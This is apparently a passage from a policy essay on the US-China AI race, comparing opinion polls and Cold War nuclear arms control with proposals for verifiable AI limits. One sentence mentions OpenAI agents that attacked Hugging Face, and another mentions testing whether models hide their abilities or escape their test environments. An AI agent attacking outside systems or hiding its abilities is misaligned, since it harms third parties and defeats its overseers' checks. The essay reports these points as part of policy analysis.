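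That question set safety only against speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey that posed a harder choice. A majority of voters still chose stricter rules, even if that could mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

Public support for AI rules doesn't seem to come from a belief that the American lead is safe. In a June 2026 survey of American adults, about three times as many said China was ahead in developing AI as said the United States was, although many weren't sure (Pew Research Center, 2026). Those who chose China were probably wrong, but a public that thinks its country is already losing should be the easiest to persuade that regulation is too risky.

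RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans consider U.S. leadership in AI important, and that it matters more to those who know AI better. People can want both leadership and safety, so a poll about only one of them is weak evidence of which one people would give up.

A summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closer to testing the race argument itself. Respondents were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic rules they were asked about. However, the claim was about innovation in general, and the survey can't show how much more support the rules would have had without that claim.

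To measure the effect of mentioning China, researchers would have to give the argument to a randomly chosen half of their sample and ask everyone about the same rule. No good experiment of this kind on AI rules seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Two related ones suggest that the effect could be real:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans different messages about AI and the environment. Favourable messages lowered support for regulation, so opinions on AI rules can shift with the way people hear about the technology.
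- *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomised experiment on Chinese internet users. Reminding them of the technology rivalry with the United States made them more willing to share their data with private companies.

Neither study tested the race argument on AI regulation. The second shows that rivalry can make people less protective of their privacy, but giving data to a Chinese company is quite different from opposing a safety law.

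Even a limit on the speed of AI development has public support. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of Americans favoured slowing it, according to *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* from Attack of the Fanboy. If the race argument is blocking such a limit, it is probably doing so by persuading politicians rather than voters.

### The argument against slowing down

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the race argument in rejecting a moratorium. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

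In the same interview, Johnson said it was fine for the companies to slow down if they wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with his reason, since China would gain as much from a voluntary slowdown by American companies as from an equally long one imposed by Congress. Part of his objection seems to be to regulation itself. Later that month he cited China in arguing against rules in general, saying that the United States should not "hyper regulate" AI because it would lose the race.

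Treasury Secretary Bessent was more explicit: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He may have been thinking more of data centres than of a moratorium. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that similar remarks he made on 8 September were aimed at people who object to data centres near their homes.

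Bessent accepts other safety measures. He told a House committee that the administration was working on a framework to speed up AI while keeping safeguards, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In November he described a dialogue in which the United States and China would exchange methods for testing models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

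The race argument can also favour regulation. Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip export restrictions to the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that strong controls on technology would let the United States regulate AI at home without giving China the advantage. On this view, people who believe in the race should support both the controls and safety rules.

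The race argument is therefore mainly an obstacle to limits on speed, and only occasionally to other rules. Even for speed, the evidence that it has been decisive is weak. Congress hasn't come close to passing such a limit, which would also face other objections, including its cost and the lack of an agreed way to measure the pace of AI. Trahan's revised bill would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors but, as Lau and colleagues describe it, wouldn't cap how fast they do so.

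Congress could test how much of the resistance is about China by voting on a limit that would take effect only after China had accepted the same limit and the United States could verify China's compliance. A member who opposed a slowdown only because of China would have little reason to vote against it.

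## What happened to restraint in the nuclear arms race?

In 1946 the United States made a conditional offer of this kind, to give up its atomic bombs once other countries had accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the offer as a way to keep the American monopoly, rejected it, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Nuclear rivals often saw each other's restraint as a manoeuvre, and they were often partly right. The United States also armed against a Soviet missile force that barely existed. But the evidence that each side armed mainly in response to the other is weaker than the phrase "arms race" suggests, and the two governments signed treaties while they still distrusted each other.

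### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch wanted the United States to reduce its stockpile in stages, each only after a matching stage of international control was in place. The Soviets wanted a ban on the bomb before any serious talks about control. They argued that negotiations could not be fair while one side had a monopoly.

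In October 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly on atomic bombs. He also warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's files that show him and Molotov working on how their refusal of the plan looked. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. In November Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviets, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. He added that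 Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Stalin had good reason for that belief. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a growing number of prominent American officials thought the United States could and should keep its monopoly. One was General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project. Truman and Baruch refused to compromise on the terms.

Ten countries on the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. Soviet suspicion of the plan was well founded, but it probably didn't decide the outcome, because Stalin wanted a bomb whatever Baruch offered. According to the US Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wasn't interested. A more generous plan might also have failed, but the United States never tried one.

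### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. According to the abstract of *Open Skies*, a scholarly work, the proposal was meant to test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament and to lift the secrecy around their armed forces.

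Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called the aerial photography proposal an "espionage plot", as quoted by the booksellers' association ABAA. He had a point, because much about American forces was already public while the Soviet Union hid nearly everything, so Washington had more to learn from the photographs. Eisenhower had also approved a high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, eight months earlier. Khrushchev had another reason to refuse, since photographs would have shown that Soviet long-range forces were weaker than Americans feared. That October the United States offered to include its bases abroad, and Moscow refused again.

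Both sides then went ahead with reconnaissance separately and in secret, as UC Santa Barbara's *The Cold War Setting* notes. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2. Khrushchev denounced American spying on the first day of a summit in Paris and walked out. According to the US State Department, the leaders had planned to discuss a possible arms control or test ban treaty at the summit.

The United States still photographed Soviet territory after the Soviets refused Open Skies. Because of that refusal, the Soviets got no photographs in return under any agreement, and the discovery of one aircraft could wreck a summit.

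### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980, the American researcher Randall Forsberg helped launch a campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982, between half a million and a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York.

When asked that November whether he had evidence of foreign involvement, President Reagan said there was plenty. He said foreign agents had gone to "help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going", but that the overwhelming majority of supporters were sincere. He also argued that the Soviets "are out ahead" and that a freeze would weaken the American case for reductions. Stalin had objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Whether Reagan was right about the balance depended on which weapons one counted. The Soviets had more and larger land-based missiles, and the United States had more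 warheads on submarines.

A memo to Reagan in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) claimed that FBI testimony directly supported his statement, but the testimony supported only part of it. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, had told Congress that the KGB, the Soviet security service, secretly passed money to the American Communist Party. Party members ran the US Peace Council, which helped plan the New York demonstration. But O'Malley also said he would not credit these groups with the large turnout.

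In March 1983 the FBI gave a fuller assessment, which a Republican congressman put into the Congressional Record (1983). The FBI did not believe the Soviets had "achieved a dominant role" in the movement or directly controlled it. Most demonstrators came from independent groups and had legitimate concerns.

The FBI did find some influence. Communists on the organising committee pushed to leave Soviet weapons out of the demonstration's demands, and the committee compromised by making the US government its "primary focus". Pravda's correspondent reported with satisfaction that he had not seen one anti-Soviet placard. According to Time's *The KGB*, KGB officers in Denmark promised to help pay for advertisements calling for a Scandinavia free of nuclear weapons.

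None of this shows that foreign agents created the freeze campaign. Forsberg's reply, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, was mostly about dates. Reagan's main source seemed to be a magazine article that said the campaign's founding conference took place a month after Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, mentioned a freeze in a speech. But the campaign had published its call for a freeze almost a year before that speech. Two Soviet guests did speak at the conference, but they were unenthusiastic about a freeze and wanted the United States to ratify an existing treaty, SALT II.

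White House staff seem to have recognised the limits of their evidence. In a January 1983 memo, *Presidential Press Conference*, deGraffenreid (1983) advised Reagan to say no more on the subject and described the president's claim as a "careful and limited statement that there is influence". Reagan had gone further, saying that agents helped create the movement.

Moscow's support for the peace movement also depended on whom the movement blamed. In January 1983 the head of the official Soviet Peace Committee announced that Eastern bloc groups would stay away from a conference in West Berlin because its participants held both superpowers equally responsible. East Germany arrested twelve pacifists who had applied to attend.

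The campaign faded after 1983 as press coverage fell and Reagan won re-election. It merged with another group in 1987. That December, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating an entire class of missiles. Reagan had said in 1982 that he wanted reductions, so the treaty can't simply count as a victory for the movement he had attacked.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war produced about three months of subfreezing temperatures on land. Critics thought the models exaggerated the effect.

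Decades later, Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected, claimed that the KGB had invented the idea of nuclear winter to stop the United States from putting Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *Higher Education and National Security* (2011), a blog post, calls this unsubstantiated. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* repeats it as fact without giving evidence, and warns that Russia plans to revive the scare.

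The best evidence against the claim that nuclear winter theory was a Soviet plot comes from American intelligence. In December 1984, the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* traced the theory to American research on dust storms on Mars and a 1982 study of smoke. Soviet work began only in 1983 and came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". The agency had strong reason to report a Soviet plot if it knew of one, and its analysts had questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected.

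The same assessment describes a large Soviet propaganda campaign that used the theory once it existed. Soviet scientists privately admitted errors that they left out of their public claims. Matt Ridley, a writer sympathetic to Tretyakov's account, concedes that Tretyakov's KGB colleagues may have exaggerated their role. The dates also weaken the story, because Sagan announced his findings in October 1983 and Europeans were protesting against the missiles by September (Knoblauch, 2014).

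The historian Paul Rubinson, whose research Knoblauch was reviewing, found that the theory caused trouble in Moscow too. A dissident named Vladimir Brodsky publicised the danger as a threat from both superpowers, and the authorities put him on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson thinks some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, took the danger seriously. In 1984, however, the CIA expected no change in Soviet weapons policy. It thought the Soviets found the science unconvincing and, more importantly, saw no sign that the United States was changing its own weapons programmes in response to the theory.

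The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still found major uncertainties at every step of estimating these effects, from the war itself to the response of the climate.

### The missile gap

Khrushchev's secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union. In 1957 it tested the first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence could not check this claim. U-2 flights covered only part of the country, so photographs showing no missiles didn't prove there were none.

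| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| US forecast of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| The same forecast, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US estimate of September 1961, using satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Likely true number in 1961 | About 4 launchers |

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and expanded the missile programmes after he won. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

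Fear of a Soviet lead, based on a mistaken estimate, helped to start the American missile expansion, and domestic pressure helped to keep it going. Eisenhower had started both main programmes before Kennedy took office. Kennedy's government kept building even after it knew, by the autumn of 1961, that any gap was in America's favour. The Air Force wanted many more missiles than it got, and cutting a popular programme would have been politically difficult.

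Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States had built more nuclear weapons than it needed. He said that in 1961 he had to plan for what the Soviets might build because he didn't know what they would build. He called the result an "action-reaction phenomenon". By 1972 the Soviets had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles, and the American buildup against a force that didn't yet exist may have helped to produce it. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

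### How much was reaction?

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this history in a 1974 article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers by American defence secretaries in the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top of the range reached the real number only nine times. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen a long way since the 1950s. Both findings count against the view that the United States was constantly exaggerating the Soviet threat and racing to meet it.

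His figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that worst-case estimates always drove the build-up. But his forecasts begin in 1962, after fears of a missile gap had passed, and a government can underestimate a rival and still react to it. Counts of missiles and bombers also leave out some reactions, such as adding warheads to existing missiles. The United States began putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences that turned out to be much smaller than planners had expected.

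The late 1960s also looked like a test of restraint. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles, and the Soviets passed that number and kept building. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, summed up the deterrence model when he told Congress that the Soviets built whether the United States was building or cutting. However, the United States had not really eased off, because it added warheads to its missiles, and a Soviet planner would have noticed.

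Researchers have tried to settle the question statistically, usually by testing whether one country's past military spending helps predict its rival's, after accounting for the rival's own past spending. The results for the superpowers are mixed, and a country's budget from the year before often predicts its spending better than anything its rival did. The economists Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found evidence that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's spending but little evidence that Greece and Turkey did, so hostility alone evidently doesn't guarantee an arms race in Richardson's sense.

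These tests can miss a real reaction. In Richardson's model, most of each rival's military effort can be a reaction to the other's. But once both sides settle at a steady level, a test that looks for changes detects no reaction. Countries may also respond to each other within the same year, or to plans that don't appear in a budget until later. The Soviet data were also poor. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence.

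The history therefore supports a weaker claim than McNamara's. Rivals reacted strongly to particular weapons and scares, but total spending also depended on budgets, technology and domestic politics.

### What the superpowers agreed on anyway

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Each country's restraint depended on the others', and the pause lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviets resumed with a large series of tests that they must have been preparing for months, and the United States started again two weeks later. Supporters of the spiral model can cite the pause as evidence for their view, while supporters of the deterrence model can cite the way the Soviets ended it.

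The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An opinion article in Common Dreams credits independent scientists, whose findings on radioactive fallout built public support for a ban. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty the next month.

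The treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and Khrushchev, who still associated inspectors with spies, had offered no more than three. Tests in the open air were much easier to detect from abroad, so banning them needed no inspectors. Because testing could continue underground, the treaty did little to slow weapons development. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests in all, about four-fifths of them underground.

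The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 went further, because it limited a weapon that both sides were building. When Robert McNamara argued in 1967 that missile defences would only make each side build more missiles, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied indignantly that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later, the treaty limited each country to two defensive sites, with 100 interceptors per site.

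By then the Soviets had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a limit would no longer keep them behind. Missile defences were expensive, and extra warheads could overwhelm them. Satellites could photograph the large radars and launch sites that a defence needed. In the treaty each country promised not to interfere with the other's means of monitoring, including satellites, although Moscow had refused American photography in 1955.

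A companion agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads. Both countries kept to the limits and competed on warheads instead, putting more on each missile, and their arsenals grew for another decade.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The 1946 dispute over whether controls or disarmament should come first closely resembles the one over AI. Baruch asked the Soviets to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs, much as Amodei asks China to accept limits while the United States keeps its lead. The ABM Treaty suggests that a follower is more willing to sign once it has caught up, which counts against plans to build the largest possible lead and then negotiate. But the Soviets signed the test ban when the United States was far ahead in missiles, so a weaker side may accept a limit that doesn't lock in its disadvantage.

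The nuclear freeze movement, like the opposition to data centres, was accused of being manipulated from abroad. The FBI, in the case of the freeze, and OpenAI, in the case of data centres, found that foreign operatives had tried to use the movement but had not created it. The Soviet effort was more serious, because Soviet allies had seats on an organising committee and changed the wording of its demands.

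Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, defends the comparison as a source of ideas but lists important differences. Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept them under tight control, whereas private companies lead in AI and the armed forces depend on those companies. He also notes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did, which could distort the debate about safety.

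Commercial use makes restraint more expensive in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. A company that gives up a model loses sales, and so do the businesses that would have built on it. Governments did not face this loss when they gave up missiles. Nuclear powers could also reach a point where more weapons added little, because each could already destroy the other, but the AI race has no agreed equivalent.

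AI systems are also harder to count than missiles. A missile silo is large and stays in one place, whereas a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. In one respect, though, AI rivals can see more than the superpowers could in 1958, because CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. Rivals can't do this with models that a company keeps in-house, and an estimate of those could be as wrong as the forecast of 500 missiles.

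## What limits can rivals accept while they distrust each other?

The United States and China have so far agreed only on AI measures that don't require either to check on the other. They have said that people should stay in charge of certain military decisions, and they have promised to talk and to warn each other of accidents. A limit on how fast either side develops frontier models would require a way to detect cheating. Cold War rivals could detect open-air nuclear tests and photograph missile sites, but the equivalent tools for AI are mostly still proposals.

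### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is clear what they agreed. But the agreement covers only the decision itself. An AI system that assessed whether an attack was under way, or ranked the possible responses, could shape a president's decision without breaking the agreement. The US government's 2022 policy was broader, promising human involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

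In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they formally established the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word. The main difference is the name of the technology, which the Chinese text calls AI and the White House calls "super intelligence", or SI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use SI, Trump's term.

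Neither text defines an incident. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date and didn't specify what information each side would share. The governments also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

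Even so, the channel could prevent a disaster. Suppose the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead. Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether this was an accident or an American attack. A call from Washington explaining that it was an accident would help, but an attacker would say the same, so logs of what the agents had done would make the call more convincing. Beijing would also have to take the call, and China's defence minister declined one from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

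The evidence for the newest agreement is one side's account. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a general to order an attack by drones that then chose their own targets, but the first would not.

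China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since such summaries leave a lot out. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

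The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. This position rules out a global regulator and probably any joint limit on speed. It doesn't contradict the understanding Bessent described, which would bind only the two countries and needs no regulator.

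Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks that week were about keeping AI under human control, which sounds like a slightly different position.

Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). No result was available in early December. AsiaOne lists tariffs, not AI, as the unfinished business for the meeting. Sources cited by Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, said the United States had cut back the summit's agenda, so a broader agreement among the G20 countries also looks unlikely.

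### Why these agreements were acceptable

All of these agreements are narrow and apply equally to both countries. They leave each side's position in the race unchanged, since none would reduce China's supply of chips or slow American progress. They also match what both governments already wanted. Neither president has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, and Xi had called for human control of AI for years.

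There was therefore little to be suspicious about, though some suspicion remained. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also predicted tighter controls on China. Beijing went to the talks anyway, and on 16 November the rule on rented chips tightened controls as predicted.

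Agreements this easy to accept reveal little about either side's intentions, but they have practical uses. Officials who have already met and exchanged phone numbers can deal with an accident faster, and they have somewhere to discuss a more demanding limit if one or both governments later want one.

### Proposals that ask for more

| Proposal | Suspicion it addresses | Stage in early December 2026 |
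|---|---|---|
| Verification of compute | The other side will cheat in secret | Research designs; no agreement uses it |
| Small unilateral steps that invite a reply | The other side's promises mean nothing | Tried by two American AI companies, not by either government |
| Safety talks kept apart from chip controls | Safety is a pretext for containment | Happening to some extent, without an agreement to do so |
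| Sharing safety research | Safety measures hold the follower back | Researchers already meet; Washington expects governments to exchange testing methods |
| Threatened sabotage | The other side will exploit restraint | A published strategy that neither government has announced as policy |

None of these proposals removes every source of suspicion. Perfect inspections, for example, would show China that the United States was obeying a freeze, but the freeze would still keep China behind.

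### Counting and checking chips

A rule on large training runs is easier to check than a rule on what a model can do, because training takes a lot of hardware. The threshold in the FRONTIER Act is 10²⁶ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of that size needs roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. With servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 40 megawatts.

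The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could check such a rule in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It would work in three steps:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know who has them.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The owner gives inspectors a record of the training. Inspectors take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, rerun parts of the training, and see whether the results match.

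Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly used 29,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the probability of missing all 29,000 is 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Better training methods would make cheating easier. If the same model needed a third as much compute each year, after two years about 3,200 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to check around 930 chips for the same 95 percent chance of catching one.

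Sampling declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones. If a country had a million chips and 7 percent were smuggled, the share that the Institute for Progress expects for China, it would have 70,000 smuggled chips, enough for two secret training runs at once. Export controls make this problem worse in one respect, because some chips that would have been sold with a record are smuggled instead. A country that makes its own chips would also have to let foreigners count what leaves its factories.

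Supporters of verification argue that a cheater has to fool several kinds of check at once. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A secret project with thousands of chips also needs electricity and engineers, and the people involved must keep quiet for years. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies still have to be built, or tested against a determined cheater.

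The country in the lead can tolerate some delay in detecting cheating. If the United States stopped AI development with a seven-month lead and discovered three months later that China had continued, it would still be about four months ahead. China has less room for error, because American cheating would widen a gap that already worries it. China should therefore want stricter inspections than the United States does, although Chinese leaders have traditionally been wary of inspectors.

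Devices that verify limits can themselves look like a threat. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. A device that reports to Washington on chips in China is hard to distinguish from a spying device. It would be better for both countries to build the device together, inspect it and install it in their own data centres.

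### Small steps that invite a reply

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension without first negotiating a treaty, which he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a series of small concessions and makes the first on schedule, whatever its rival does. It invites the rival to respond in kind but doesn't demand it. If the rival responds, the next concession is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore its position, then tries again. Throughout, it keeps the weapons it needs to defend itself.

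Osgood wanted the concessions to act as costly signals. Announcing them in advance also makes them harder to dismiss as accidents or signs of weakness.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev announced comparable Soviet steps eight days later, with no treaty and no inspections. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and leaders on both sides worried about who would end up with its weapons. The lack of inspections also left later American governments unsure how much of its pledge Russia had carried out.

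For AI, the first steps could be modest. The United States might let Chinese researchers watch a safety test of an American model, then announce a two-week pause in the largest training runs, then a four-week pause if China matched the first. Going step by step limits how much a country loses if its rival cheats. An unmatched two-week pause would shorten a seven-month lead by about 7 percent, while an unmatched 14-week pause would shorten it by nearly half. However, a pause can't work as a signal if the rival can't see it, so even GRIT needs some form of verification.

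Anthropic and OpenAI have already made matching pledges on outside evaluators, but the two companies share a country and a legal system, and their staff have many acquaintances in common.

Critics think a hostile rival would take the concessions and give nothing back. They could cite Beijing's cool response to the resumed H20 chip sales in 2025, but that was a weak test because the United States hadn't announced the sales as a first step or asked for anything similar in return. The more serious problem is that Osgood wanted the first side to keep making concessions for some time without a response. An American president who did that would repeatedly face the argument that restraint lets China win the race.

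### Should safety talks leave out chips?

Chinese officials have good reason to distrust safety proposals that come with chip controls, as Amodei's did. One remedy is to discuss the two subjects in separate talks, run by different officials, and to agree that neither side will demand concessions on chips in return for progress on safety. The two countries could then work on accidents without China having to endorse the controls or the United States having to lift them.

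The week of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that rivals can accept some limits while they compete. Three days after the United States announced its rule on rented chips, the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

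But the separation is fragile. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington also mixes subjects. Asia Times reported that managing the risks of frontier models and protecting intellectual property were both set to top the agenda in September. Intellectual property includes the dispute over distillation, which is about Chinese companies catching up.

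Another objection is that a rival could use talks to gain time. China could discuss safety for two years while it built chip factories, and the United States could do the same while it extended its lead. Talks carry little risk until one side slows down in the hope of a deal. Deadlines help limit that risk. A government could offer a pause that ends automatically after, say, three months unless the other side has let inspectors in.

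Some people want the United States to offer China access to chips in exchange for safety commitments, rather than keep the two issues separate. They see export controls as the best leverage the United States has, and argue that relaxing them early would give it up. The argument has force, because it is hard to make a buyer return chips. But if Washington intends to keep the controls whatever China does about safety, they give China no reason to accept a limit.

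The value of this leverage also depends on the chip. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own. An offer to sell more H200s might therefore get little in return. Access to better chips, or to the machines that make them, would be worth far more to Beijing but riskier for Washington to grant. Washington could allow shipments in stages, only to data centres that inspectors can visit, and stop them if China broke the agreement. This would give China a reason to accept inspections, though critics would still worry about the chips already delivered.

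### Sharing safety research

Neither side has to stop developing AI to share research, so sharing largely avoids the charge of containment. The US and Chinese governments could exchange ways of testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon, hide its abilities or escape its test environment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes an exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. This would be a modest start, since the practices might already be public.

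Researchers have gone further on their own. Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements on catastrophic risks through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statements don't bind governments, but they give officials a list of subjects that experts on both sides consider worth discussing.

Washington's main worry, that safety research would help China build better AI, is reasonable. Training models on human feedback began largely as a way to make them do what people want, but it also helped turn them into commercial products. A test for dangerous biological knowledge can also reveal which knowledge is dangerous.

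Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered these risks for each research area in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), asking whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. Research on verification and shared protocols looked relatively suitable. This is convenient because a lack of verification tools is holding back the more ambitious proposals. Either government would also find it harder to dismiss a method as a trick if American and Chinese engineers had developed it together.

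### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a limit that doesn't depend on goodwill. No country would try to gain control of everyone else through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation to some extent.

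A government carrying out the threat would first spy on the project, then covertly interfere with training, then attack data centres or their power supply with software, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making these stages clear to rivals in advance and building data centres away from cities. Although Wang had run his "AI War" advertisement only two months earlier, they also argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China would notice it and respond.

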